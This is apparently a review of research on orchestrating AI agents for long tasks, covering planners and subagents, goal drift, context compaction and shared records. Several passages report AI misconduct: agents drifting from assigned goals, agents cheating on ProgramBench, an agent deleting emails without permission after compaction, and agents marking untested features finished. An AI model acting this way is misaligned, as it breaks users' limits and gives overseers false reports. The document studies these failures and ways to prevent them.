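Deng and colleagues compared HTN-Orchestrate with three other agent setups, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in all four. ReAct is a basic single agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools. DeepSeek Harness is a single agent with a command line and a file editor. In Agent Team, a main agent hands out work to parallel subagents without keeping a tree of tasks. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and the other benchmarks contain difficult science problems. All scores are percentages.

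| Benchmark | ReAct | DeepSeek Harness | Agent Team | HTN-Orchestrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 73.9 | 80.3 | 87.3 | 89.7 |
| FrontierScience-Research | 25.0 | 31.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 74.0 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| SUPERChem (chemistry) | 65.2 | 66.8 | 68.8 | 73.4 |
| PRL-Bench (physics) | 36.1 | 39.9 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

HTN-Orchestrate came first on every benchmark, although its lead over Agent Team on FrontierScience-Research was two questions out of 60. Agent Team did far better than ReAct at web research but scored below DeepSeek Harness on the olympiad and physics problems, so using several agents did not always beat using one well-equipped agent. HTN-Orchestrate launched an average of 23 workers per question on a sample from BrowseComp, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

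Deng and colleagues tested which parts of the system helped by removing them one at a time and running each version once on the same 200 BrowseComp questions. The full system answered 184 correctly, and the version that planned everything in advance answered 181. Replacing each local orchestrator and its workers with a single researcher lowered the score to 179, as did forbidding a second tree.

All of these differences could be due to chance. The full system got 8 questions right that the version with advance planning got wrong, and the reverse happened with 5. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time. The five-question gaps would occur about a quarter to a third of the time. Part of the problem is that the planner split a task on the basis of earlier results in only 57 of the 200 questions, so delayed planning had few chances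 to help. The version with single researchers took 28 minutes per question on average, half as long as the full system took.

### A new subagent for every subtask

AOrchestra's orchestrator can only delegate a subtask or finish, so it can't open files or run commands itself. To delegate, it specifies a subagent's instruction, context, tools and model. The subagent works for up to 50 steps and returns a summary, any files it produced and any error messages. The orchestrator then designs the next subagent, up to a limit of ten attempts. Because it commits to only one subtask at a time, it can change direction after each report.

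With Gemini-3-Flash in both roles, AOrchestra solved 80% of GAIA tasks, compared with 49% for ReAct. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and requests from open-source software projects, it solved 82%, compared with 64% for ReAct. But an average GAIA task cost $0.79 with AOrchestra and $0.07 with ReAct, so the same money would pay for about eleven ReAct attempts. On SWE-Bench, ReAct solved 82% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, the same share that AOrchestra solved in one. This comparison slightly favours ReAct, because someone would still have to recognise the successful attempt. On GAIA, ReAct solved only 66% of tasks within three attempts, so repetition alone doesn't explain AOrchestra's lead there.

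The quality of the lone agent may explain more. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the same model while testing their own system. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in each paper, including results for mini-SWE-agent, a simple lone programming agent.

| Benchmark | System | Ruan and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
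| GAIA | ReAct | 49.1 | 69.1 |
| GAIA | mini-SWE-agent | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| GAIA | AOrchestra | 80.0 | 76.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | ReAct | 64 | 53 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 56 | 75 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | AOrchestra | 82 | 76 |

AOrchestra's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 22 points to about 1 on GAIA and from 26 points to 1 on SWE-Bench. Its own scores changed much less than the lone agents' scores. The two groups may have drawn different samples of SWE-Bench tasks, but a lone agent's tools and prompts can probably matter as much as the choice between one agent and several. A large gain over a single weak baseline is therefore poor evidence that orchestration helps.

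The planner's ability does matter. When Ruan and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, a small model, as the orchestrator and kept Gemini-3-Flash for the subagents, success on GAIA fell from 80% to 57%. Training the small model on about 2,000 recorded orchestration runs raised success to 68%. Feng and colleagues also trained a small orchestrator, raising its success on GAIA from 67.5% to 77.9%. These results fit the earlier calculation, in which an unreliable division of the task cancelled much of the benefit of checking the parts.

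### When the facts change and the plan doesn't

Plan drift is the growing gap during a run between what the agents are doing and what the original task requires. It can happen even when every agent does its subtask correctly, if the facts change but the plan doesn't. Often the facts are new only to the planner, for example when a subagent discovers that a tool it needs doesn't work. METR saw a similar problem in its runs when Claude Code stuck to a poor plan.

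Systems that plan everything in advance are the most vulnerable when a task changes partway through. GAIA2, a harder successor to GAIA, includes tasks whose requirements change while the agent works, such as when a reply to an email alters what it should do next. AutoAgents, which designs its team of agents before starting, solved none of these tasks with any of the three models that Feng and colleagues tested. AOrchestra can adapt, but only between subagents. With Gemini-3-Flash, it solved 19% of the changing tasks and 40% of GAIA2 overall, while ReAct, which uses a single agent, solved 28% and 47%. A single agent has an advantage on changing tasks because it sees the change itself and can respond in its next step.

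Feng and colleagues give a simple formula for the chance that an orchestrator intervenes in time if it can act only when a subagent finishes. Suppose the subagent works for *H* steps, a problem is equally likely to appear at any of them, and the orchestrator must deal with it within *d* steps to save the work. The probability is then *d*/*H*, or 10% with 50 steps and a margin of 5. Longer subtasks mean fewer interruptions for the subagent but make it more likely that the orchestrator will intervene too late.

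PORCHESTRA, their own system, lets a subagent pause at any step and ask for a change. Its message describes its progress, the requested change and the tool outputs that support the request. The orchestrator can then give it a different subgoal, more context, other tools or more steps, or stop it. If the subagent continues, it keeps its history, whereas AOrchestra would have to start a new subagent.

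With Gemini-3-Flash in both roles, PORCHESTRA solved 54% of GAIA2, compared with 47% for ReAct. On the other two benchmarks, it beat the best single agent by only 2 to 3 points. The ability to ask for changes therefore helped most on GAIA2, where conditions change. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the subagents' model, PORCHESTRA solved 55.5% of GAIA2, compared with 44.5% for ReAct, and cost 36% less per task, partly because each subagent received a small context and only the tools it needed. This second comparison is weaker because the orchestrator still used Gemini-3-Flash.

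Feng and colleagues also tested the requests directly by taking tools away from subagents at random moments. PORCHESTRA recovered in 92% of cases, after an average delay of 1.67 steps. They then replaced the requests with orchestrator checks every 5, 10 or 20 steps. On GAIA2, frequent checks helped with the changing tasks but could lower success overall, because they interrupted subagents that had no problem. When the orchestrator stepped in only after an error or at the end of a subtask, it missed problems that produced no error message.

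### Division, final checks and saved state

OneDayAgent handles everyday requests, such as researching a topic and then editing a slide deck. It splits a request into at most six subtasks and carries them out one after another. Later subtasks get the answers and files from earlier ones but not the full record of how the agent produced them. A final step checks the result against the original request and sends any faults for repair.

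In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested the division of work and the final check separately on 104 tasks, using the model GLM-5.2. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Version | Score | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither division nor final check | 0.771 | 27.6 minutes |
| Division only | 0.804 | 38.1 minutes |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 minutes |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 minutes |

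Dividing the work and adding a final check each brought the same gain, but the check took 2 extra minutes and division took more than 10. The two together added less than the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they fix some of the same failures. These gains are small and uncertain. Some of the improvement from the final check alone is probably random variation between runs, because the system made repairs in only about four tasks, and each repair would have had to raise its task's score by nearly 0.9 to account for the whole improvement. The version with only the final check also scored higher than the full system on 17 tasks.

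The experiment does not show how much goal reminders help, because no version of the system removed them alone. OneDayAgent keeps the original request in view when it compresses its history and uses it again in the final check. Every version also kept saved state on. Zheng and colleagues explain that without it, the context overflowed or the system lost intermediate results and could not complete tasks. If so, saved state may matter more than either of the parts they measured, but they give no scores to show how much more.

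None of these experiments with HTN-Orchestrate, AOrchestra, PORCHESTRA and OneDayAgent measured task length by how long a person would take. Feng and colleagues found that PORCHESTRA's lead grew on longer tasks, but they defined length as the fewest actions in any successful run. The minutes reported for HTN-Orchestrate and OneDayAgent are running times. Answering a question, fixing a bug or editing slides probably takes a person minutes or hours. Only 35 of OneDayAgent's 104 runs filled the context window far enough to trigger compaction. Much web research also splits easily into separate searches, and METR doesn't count that kind of work as a long task. These results are evidence that orchestration helps on fairly short tasks, but they can't show that it lets a model complete tasks longer than the roughly 16 hours that single agents already manage on METR's suite.

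### When agents leave the goal

Plans can also drift while the facts stay the same, because an agent gradually stops pursuing its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this by putting four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The stocks that served this goal were bad for profits, and vice versa. The agent then received news articles and emails that pushed it toward the competing goal without telling it to switch.

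The researchers measured drift as the drop in the share of the budget that the agent put into the right stocks, compared with an undisturbed run. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift was 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make profits. Also telling the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one reduced drift for every model.

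Another of their experiments more closely resembles a hierarchy. The agent had to pursue profits for a while as a step toward its real goal of cutting emissions, much like a subtask a planner might set. It then had to notice that this phase was over and switch. The longer the first phase lasted, the worse the agents generally did afterward. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought only the right stocks after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it was sometimes slow to sell the old ones. The other models also failed to sell old holdings more often than they failed to buy the right new ones.

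Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by rewriting the first phase. Most drift disappeared when they replaced that phase with an equally long stretch of a single repeated token, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own replies with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of replies. They concluded that agents tend to continue the pattern of behavior in their context, although most of the correlations supporting this conclusion weren't statistically significant. The explanation resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in simple additions, but here the agent repeats a purpose instead of an error.

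### Drift passed from one agent to another

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, the models showed almost no drift over 30 steps under the original pressure.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. The instructions and the goal stayed the same, but the context contained GPT-4o mini's decisions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal. When the older model had spent 32 steps on a temporary goal and then failed to switch back, GPT-5.1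 was the only model that always recovered within ten steps.

In that last test, most of the models that failed still followed the correct goal when investing new money, but they left the old money where GPT-4o mini had invested it. Unclear instructions caused part of the problem. With the older transcript in its context, GPT-5-mini recovered fully only after the researchers explicitly told it that the budget it had to use included the stocks it already held.

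A second simulation gave weaker results. The agents had to order a hospital queue so that insured patients came before uninsured ones, despite messages and patient deaths that gave them reasons to put the sickest first. Most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. They also note that the runs differed in length and that models may have preferences about insurance and medical need.

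Neither simulation had a planner handing work to subagents. In a real hierarchy, a subagent usually gets a summary instead of another agent's full transcript, so it has far fewer examples of bad behavior to imitate. But it still inherits the earlier agents' work. In a software project, code written for the wrong purpose would be the counterpart of the unsold stocks. A new subagent might write its own part correctly and leave that code in place, unless it is told to review existing work.

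### A planner that does none of the work

These experiments suggest a reason for the planner to delegate subtasks rather than carry them out itself. Its context then consists mainly of the goal, the subtasks and the reports, without a long record of work on any one subgoal. If agents drift because they imitate what is in their context, such a planner should drift less. Ending a subagent's context with its subtask can also limit the damage if the subagent drifts. Cursor, a maker of AI programming software, used separate planners in its long software projects.

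It is still an inference that a planner drifts less when it does none of the work itself. AOrchestra's orchestrator and HTN-Orchestrate's planner execute nothing, but Ruan et al. and Deng et al. measured correct answers and completed tasks, not how well the planner kept to its goal. A proper test would give the same model the same task twice, once with the planner allowed to do some of the work and once without, and compare the drift. The benefit may also be small for recent models, which barely drifted in Menon et al.'s simulation until they inherited another agent's history.

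The drawback is that the planner gets information about the work only through reports. Even with the goal in its context, it can send agents in the wrong direction because the reports omitted the refunds in the cinema's spreadsheets. PORCHESTRA's requests help when a subagent detects a problem, but a subagent that misinterprets its subtask and makes smooth progress has no reason to send one.

One of OneDayAgent's runs shows why it matters to check the work itself and not just reports about it. The user wanted changes to a slide deck, but the subtask for making them failed with a file error. The system's summary included the failure, the final check found that the deck was missing, and the repair step produced it. If the summary had wrongly listed the subtask as successful, a planner that relied on reports would have accepted the result. The final check could still have found that the deck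 was missing, because it also looks at the files.

A planner could do the same during the run by opening files and running tests while leaving the changes to subagents. This seems better for long tasks because the planner would still stay out of most of the work and would rely less on subagents' reports. But each inspection uses up part of the planner's context window, and on a task of several days the planner's context will also need compaction, which can delete the rules the planner was supposed to enforce.

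## What agents forget when their context fills up

When an agent's context window fills up during a long task, the agent can't continue until the scaffold removes something. Models also use long inputs less well than short ones, so an agent's performance can drop while the window still has plenty of room. Subagents that start with empty contexts could relieve both problems, but so could a good summary of the history, which lets a single agent continue without coordination. How much orchestration can add here depends on what agents lose when they continue from a summary.

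### Decline before the window is full

The second problem is usually called context rot, after a 2025 report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber of Chroma, a database company. They found that models performed worse as inputs got longer, even when the input contained the information the model needed.

Newer models still do worse as their input grows. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens, and most got steadily worse up to 128,000. Some dropped sharply beyond that. Between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, GLM-4.7's score fell from 30.1 to 7.0 and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 12 points. A sudden drop can also mean that the text no longer fits in the model's context window, so the steady decline at shorter lengths is better evidence of context rot. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and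 128,000 tokens among 26 models answering questions about documents, though one model lost nothing. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy even between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, and they made the least use of evidence near the middle of the text.

The size of the loss depends on what the model has to do with the text. In *LEAPS* (2026), models recalled facts about as well from 128,000 tokens as from 8,000, but as the text grew they got steadily worse at state tracking, or following a long chain of changes where missing one spoils the result. An agent on a long project does a lot of state tracking, such as working out which version of a function is current, but unlike a model in a reading test, it can often open the file and check.

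### How compaction works

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual procedure when an agent's context fills up. The scaffold counts tokens as the agent works and prompts the model for a summary when the count reaches a threshold, typically 90 to 95% of the window. OpenCode, the open-source scaffold they used, prompts the model to include what the agent has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing and what comes next, along with important technical decisions and any user requests or constraints that should persist. The scaffold then discards the history and opens a new context with its standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue.

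Compaction doesn't change the agent's files. At each later compaction, the model summarises the previous summary together with the new work, so information that exists only in the context lasts to the end of the task only if every summary includes it.

Suppose the cinema asked the agent not to alter the original spreadsheets, and the agent later found that refunds appear as negative sales. If the summary mentions neither, the agent can still find the code it wrote to handle refunds, but the cinema's request isn't written down anywhere else.

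The timing of compaction matters too. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that waiting until the window is nearly full leaves outdated or mistaken text in the agent's context for many steps, while compacting at fixed intervals often interrupts a subgoal and deletes what the agent needs to finish it. *AutoCompact* (2026) trained coding agents to choose when to compact, which raised their success rates on two sets of real software issues. *CompactionRL* (2026) also improved results by training models to write summaries that lead to task success. A single agent's losses from compaction are therefore likely to shrink as developers train agents to compact their context.

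The main benefit of compaction may simply be that it lets the agent continue. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that most of the gain from managing the context came from preventing failures when the window overflowed, and that the gain grew as the window got smaller. Summaries aren't always necessary. In *The Complexity Trap* (2025), agents that replaced old tool outputs with a placeholder solved about as many software issues as agents that summarised their history.

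### Scores after repeated compaction

Most of these experiments used fairly short tasks. Salle and colleagues wanted to know what happens over runs of several hours, with many compactions. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which have context windows of about a million tokens, and the older GPT-5.3-Codex, which has 400,000. The tasks came from three benchmarks:

- PaperBench asks an agent to write the code needed to reproduce a machine-learning paper. The agents had ten hours for each of three papers.
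- ProgramBench asks an agent to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The agents had six hours for each of two file browsers.
- PostTrainBench asks an agent to improve a small language model's score on a given test within ten hours, using one graphics processor. The agents trained two models for three tests each.

The researchers first varied the compaction threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest, both averaged two or fewer compactions per run. Yet the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 barely changed on PaperBench and ProgramBench. On PostTrainBench, the results varied too much to support a conclusion for any model. Gemini compacted only about once per run even at the lowest threshold, so its results are of little use for judging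 the effect of compaction.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the exception. On PaperBench, it scored about 0.60 out of 1 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above, but 0.38 at 160,000. Its ProgramBench scores stayed roughly level.

The unchanged scores also put a limit on how much context rot could have hurt performance. With a higher threshold, an agent compacts less often but spends more time working with a long context. Neither higher nor lower thresholds worked better for the two newer models, so the losses from compaction and from long contexts were either both small or cancelled each other out. But the highest threshold was only 38% of the million-token windows, so the experiment didn't test how these models perform with a nearly full window.

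Across all benchmarks and thresholds, GPT-5.3-Codex did worse in runs with more than about 8 compactions, and runs with 16 or more scored about 0.10 below the average for their task. GPT-5.4 showed no such decline. Compaction may not explain all of the decline, because an agent in trouble takes more steps and so compacts more often. In the PaperBench runs with the most compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex spent most of its time repeating the same tests and rereading files. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that compaction raised the share of long, repetitive runs from 11% to 23% among weaker data-analysis agents that tended to stop early, but changed little for the agents that investigated most thoroughly.

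Salle and colleagues then held the threshold at 160,000 tokens and compared five ways of compacting the context. Besides the default summary, they tried clearing old tool outputs between summaries, saving the full history to a file the agent could consult, removing older written reasoning before the summary, and having a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, write the summary. None of these clearly changed Claude Opus 4.6's results on PaperBench. The table shows the two OpenAI models' scores.

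| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Default summary | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Old tool outputs cleared as well | about the same | about the same |
| Full history saved to a file | about the same | 0.24 |
| Older reasoning removed first | 0.43 | about the same |
| Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No method beat the default by more than chance could explain. Each score is based on only about six runs (two for each paper), so differences between individual scores are uncertain. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 14 points lower with its history saved to a file, even though saving it takes nothing away from the agent. Either the agent wasted context reading the file, or runs vary enough by chance to produce such a drop. The averages also exclude runs without a valid submission, which were common on the other two benchmarks.

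Agents that use recent models with large context windows can still make progress on a project of several hours, even after a dozen compactions. This weakens the case for using subagents to deal with full windows, at least on projects like these.

### Progress in files and progress in the context

Salle and colleagues think their benchmarks are unusually forgiving because the goal is fixed from the start, no user intervenes, and the agent can reread its work from disk after a compaction.

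Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in *CompAct-Bench*. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, took one run of each and stopped it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of twelve models then compressed the history to a tenth of its length, and the original agent continued from the summary. On average it completed only 56.7% of the tasks, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve.

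The effect of the stopping point depended on the kind of task. The table gives the average success rates for web-research questions and software repairs. In the last column, the agent kept the files it had changed but received no history or summary.

| Point of compaction | Web research, with summary | Software, with summary | Software, files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
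| Halfway | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| Three quarters | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

In web research, the evidence exists only in the context, so a later compaction puts more of it at risk. In software tasks, where the finished work is in the files, the agent did no better with a summary than without one a quarter of the way through. Later, a summary raised its score by about 14 points, probably because it recorded decisions, rejected ideas and remaining steps that the agent couldn't see in the code.

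Chen and colleagues also found that when a summary left out information or progress, the agent often repeated work until it ran out of actions. The agent was more likely to stop too early when a summary presented a tentative finding as settled.

The losses are probably larger than they would be in normal use. The software histories averaged fewer than 9,000 tokens, too short for any scaffold to need to compact them, and the summaries had to be very short. The agent also got only as many further actions as the original run had needed, so a slightly slower route counted as a failure even if the summary was good. The difference between the two kinds of task is more reliable than the overall percentages, because the same restrictions applied to both.

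### Rules that disappear

An agent can forget how it was supposed to work without its benchmark score changing. ProgramBench's instructions contain three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program into its submission, must not use the internet and must write an original implementation. Salle and colleagues checked whether each summary still contained these rules, using the two programs from the main experiment and a third. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, even though the instructions for writing the summary were to include constraints that should persist.

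The first compaction dropped about 31% of the rules, and each of the next nine dropped on average about 7% of those that remained. A rule kept in the first summary is therefore fairly likely to be kept in the next. If every compaction had dropped 31%, almost no rules would have been left after ten. The 7% may be too high for a typical model, because the GPT models dropped more rules and, since they compacted more often, count for more in the later averages. GPT-5.3-Codex left out all three rules in 80% of its summaries, GPT-5.4 in 25% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

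Agents in these runs began to cheat before the first compaction, so lost rules don't explain when the cheating started. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to repeat it in a summary.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions between people and Claude Code. The users had given 269 constraints before a compaction, and the next summary preserved 81% of them. The summaries omitted 6.2% of feature requirements, such as a button that a page should have. They omitted 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. A feature may already be visible in the code, but an agent usually can't tell from the code which file it was supposed to leave alone.

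Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Lost in Context Compaction* how such a loss can cause harm. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, they told it to continue but didn't give it permission to delete anything, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session the researchers describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) likewise found that agents followed their constraints when compaction kept them, but often didn't when it removed them.

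In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted constraints into long records of chats, tool use and research. On average, only 17% survived compaction. Among 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software issues, no method kept more than 28.6%. These figures are far below the 81% that Salle and colleagues found, probably in part because most summaries came from smaller open-weight models. Many records also joined separate conversations, which can make an early instruction look irrelevant to what follows. GPT-5.4-mini preserved up to 98% of the constraints in one setting and as few as 6.7% in another, so the type of conversation matters as well as the model.

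This kind of loss seems fairly easy to prevent. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any constraints to a separate list, which the scaffold attached to every summary. More than 90% of constraints then survived, and a model followed them in 93 to 96% of multiple-choice tests. Keeping the task text is enough to preserve rules in the original task. Salle and colleagues point out that the agents in *The Complexity Trap* always kept this text, so they couldn't lose its rules. Neither remedy requires a second agent to do any of the project's work.

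### A separate context for each subtask

Delegating to subagents keeps most of the work out of the planner's context, so there is less to summarise. Suppose each subtask takes 80,000 tokens of work and the scaffold compacts the context at 180,000. A lone agent reaches that limit during the third subtask. A planner that spends 2,000 tokens on each briefing and 2,000 on each report can complete 45 subtasks before it reaches the limit. Those subtasks contain 3.6 million tokens of work, 20 times as much as the lone agent can do before compacting.

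A subagent's report can lose details just as a summary can, but the subagent writes it at the end of a subtask, when the result is known, rather than whenever the context window fills. Rules such as the cinema's request to leave the spreadsheets alone stay in the planner's context, but the planner has to repeat them in every relevant briefing. If the planner omits the request once, one subtask may go wrong, whereas a lone agent that omits it from a summary may lose it for the rest of the run.

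*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tested when separate contexts help. Agents were given packages of instructions and scripts for parts of a task. In one arrangement, the agent loaded the instructions into its own context and followed them. In the other, it passed the subtask to a subagent, which received the instructions in an empty context and returned only its result.

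Packages written by people rarely specified what a subtask needed and what it should return. With these packages, loading the instructions worked at least as well as using subagents. The researchers then created packages that stated the inputs and outputs clearly. With those, subagents did better, especially when the model was small, and they kept their advantage as the researchers filled the main context with descriptions of irrelevant tools. With stronger models such as GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6, subagents shortened the longest context in the run on more than 80% of tasks, but they used many more tokens in total because each one needed information that the main agent already had.

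The experiment supports the idea that fresh contexts reduce the harm from long inputs, provided the subtasks have clear boundaries. But the researchers derived those boundaries from successful runs on the same tasks. On a new project, the planner would have to find them in advance. The experiment also didn't compare subagents with compaction, so a single agent with a good summary might have done as well.

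### Subagents against compaction

Direct comparisons with compaction mostly come from web search and question answering. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to run what it calls an agent swarm. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* announcement says that the model can direct up to 100 subagents and finish up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Moonshot AI published these scores on BrowseComp, the benchmark of hard web-research questions:

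| Arrangement | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 60.6 |
| Single agent with context management | 74.9 |
| Agent swarm | 78.4 |

Better context management alone accounted for 14.3 of the swarm's 17.8-point advantage over the plain single agent. The remaining 3.5 points could come from the subagents' separate contexts or from extra searching, since the scores don't show how much computation each arrangement used. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many items, the swarm scored 79.0 and the single agent 72.7, but a single agent with context management had no reported score. *AgentSwing* (2026) found that even crude methods help on BrowseComp, where agents that discarded their whole history or kept only the last few turns did better than agents that didn't manage their context.

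Two other systems fall between a single agent and a team. In Context-Folding (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an agent branches off to work on a subtask, then replaces the steps it took with a short summary. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab load a long text into a programming environment, where the model examines it with code and calls itself on selected pieces. Salle and colleagues report that both systems did better than compaction.

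Compaction works much better on some tasks than others. A GPT-5 agent with compaction scored 70.5 on a version of BrowseComp but only 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer depends on almost every line of the input. A short summary has room for the few facts that answer a research question, but not for a whole document. Dividing the document among separate model calls clearly helps on tasks like OOLONG-Pairs. But Salle and colleagues note that the agent in these comparisons received the long input at the start. On a long project, the agent produces most of its context itself and can usually store the results in files.

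Salle and colleagues therefore proposed comparing subagents with the best form of compaction in the same scaffold, but left it to future work. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, came close to this comparison. They used OpenAI's Codex scaffold and three hard ProgramBench tasks: a viewer for differences between files, a tool that shrinks web style sheets and a compiler. A single agent first worked on each program for 8 to 12 hours, until its score was rising only slowly. From that same code, the researchers continued in three ways:

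- The agent resumed its old session and relied on Codex's automatic compaction.
- A single agent started with an empty context, which the researchers cleared again every three hours.
- A new main agent started with an empty context and could use up to 20 subagents at a time.

Six comparisons covered GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. In all six, the single agent with the cleared context was ahead of the resumed session over the first hour, but in five the two ended with similar scores.

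The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol on the file viewer. The resumed agent spent its first hour checking only syntax highlighting, the one unfinished item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests as at the start. The agents with fresh contexts read the notes and the manual, checked many different features and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. This fits an argument in *SwarmResearch* (2026) that a long history keeps an agent attached to its current approach. In a case like this, the problem is what the agent still remembers, so a more complete summary might have made it worse.

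The group with subagents improved sooner than the single agent with fresh contexts, but it was more expensive. Its cost was 1.3 to 2.2 times the single agent's when both ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and three to five times when both ran GPT-6.1 Sol. When Lyu and colleagues compared the two at equal cost, the group's score was about the same with GPT-5.6 Sol and about 1.5 points lower with GPT-6.1 Sol. A single agent could therefore get most of the benefit of an empty context by starting again from its files.

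Lyu and colleagues chose the three tasks and ran each arrangement only a few times. They used Codex's default compaction, and a better method might have narrowed the early gap. Rebuilding a program also suits both compaction and fresh starts, because the goal never changes, the progress is saved in the files, and the agent can run the original program to see what is still wrong. Subagents might have a larger advantage on a project where a user keeps adding instructions, if the planner's context stays short enough to hold them all. But they could also do worse, because every new instruction would have to reach each subagent it affects.

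## Shared memory and checking between agents

The agents that restarted with empty contexts in Lyu and colleagues' experiment could continue the work because an earlier agent had left code and notes. Subagents also depend on such records, since an agent's context disappears when its work ends. On a task longer than any one agent's run, later agents have only the information that earlier ones wrote down, and a mistake in the records can mislead any agent that reads it.

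### What has to outlive an agent

A new agent needs to know the goal, any limits on how to pursue it, what earlier agents decided and why, which work is finished, and which faults remain. In the cinema project, the records would have to include the request to leave the original spreadsheets alone and a note that negative sales are refunds. An agent without that explanation might make the numbers positive and count every refund as a sale.

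Groups of agents usually combine several kinds of records. One is version control, software such as Git that keeps every saved version of a project's files.

| Record | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Progress file | Decisions, reasons and next steps in plain language | Contains only what the last agent thought worth writing |
| Task list | Showing what is finished and what remains | An agent can mark unfinished work as finished |
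| Version control | Recovering earlier versions and seeing every change | Shows what changed more reliably than why |
| Message board | Sharing findings while several agents work | Agents miss new entries unless they look again |

*Diagnosing Failure Modes of Shared-State Collaboration in Resource-Constrained Visual Agents* (2026) describes a board to which agents can only add entries. Each entry has a note, its author and, optionally, a pointer to the page or part of an image that supports the note. Another agent can use the pointer to check the note against the evidence.

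A small experiment in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested the value of recording decisions. The test project had two interchangeable login modules, and nothing in the code showed which one the team had chosen. Agents in a later session who had no record of the choice judged the modules equally suitable, guessed, and picked the wrong one every time, while agents with the record always picked the right one. The result was the same for a small model and a leading one, over five trials each. No model can work out a decision that isn't in the files, so better models won't remove the need for this kind of memory.

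### A handover between sessions

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) describes a scaffold for building web applications over many sessions, each of which starts with an empty context. In this post and its later ones, Anthropic is reporting on its own models, so the posts are better evidence of the problems its engineers met than of the size of the improvements.

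Notes on the post *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* list three recurring failures. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with the code half-finished. Later agents saw that much of the project was already built and declared it complete. Agents also marked features as finished without testing them the way a user would.

Anthropic's solution starts with an initializer agent, which runs once. It writes a script that starts the program, a progress file and a list of more than 200 features, and saves the first version in Git. Coding agents then take over one after another, each building a single feature. Applied to the cinema project, with the steps that the blog *Seven Mental · 心智七篇* summarises, a handover would go like this:

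1. The new agent reads the progress file, which says that the attendance totals work but the web page lists two films twice.
2. It reads the Git history to see what the last agent changed, and starts the program with the script.
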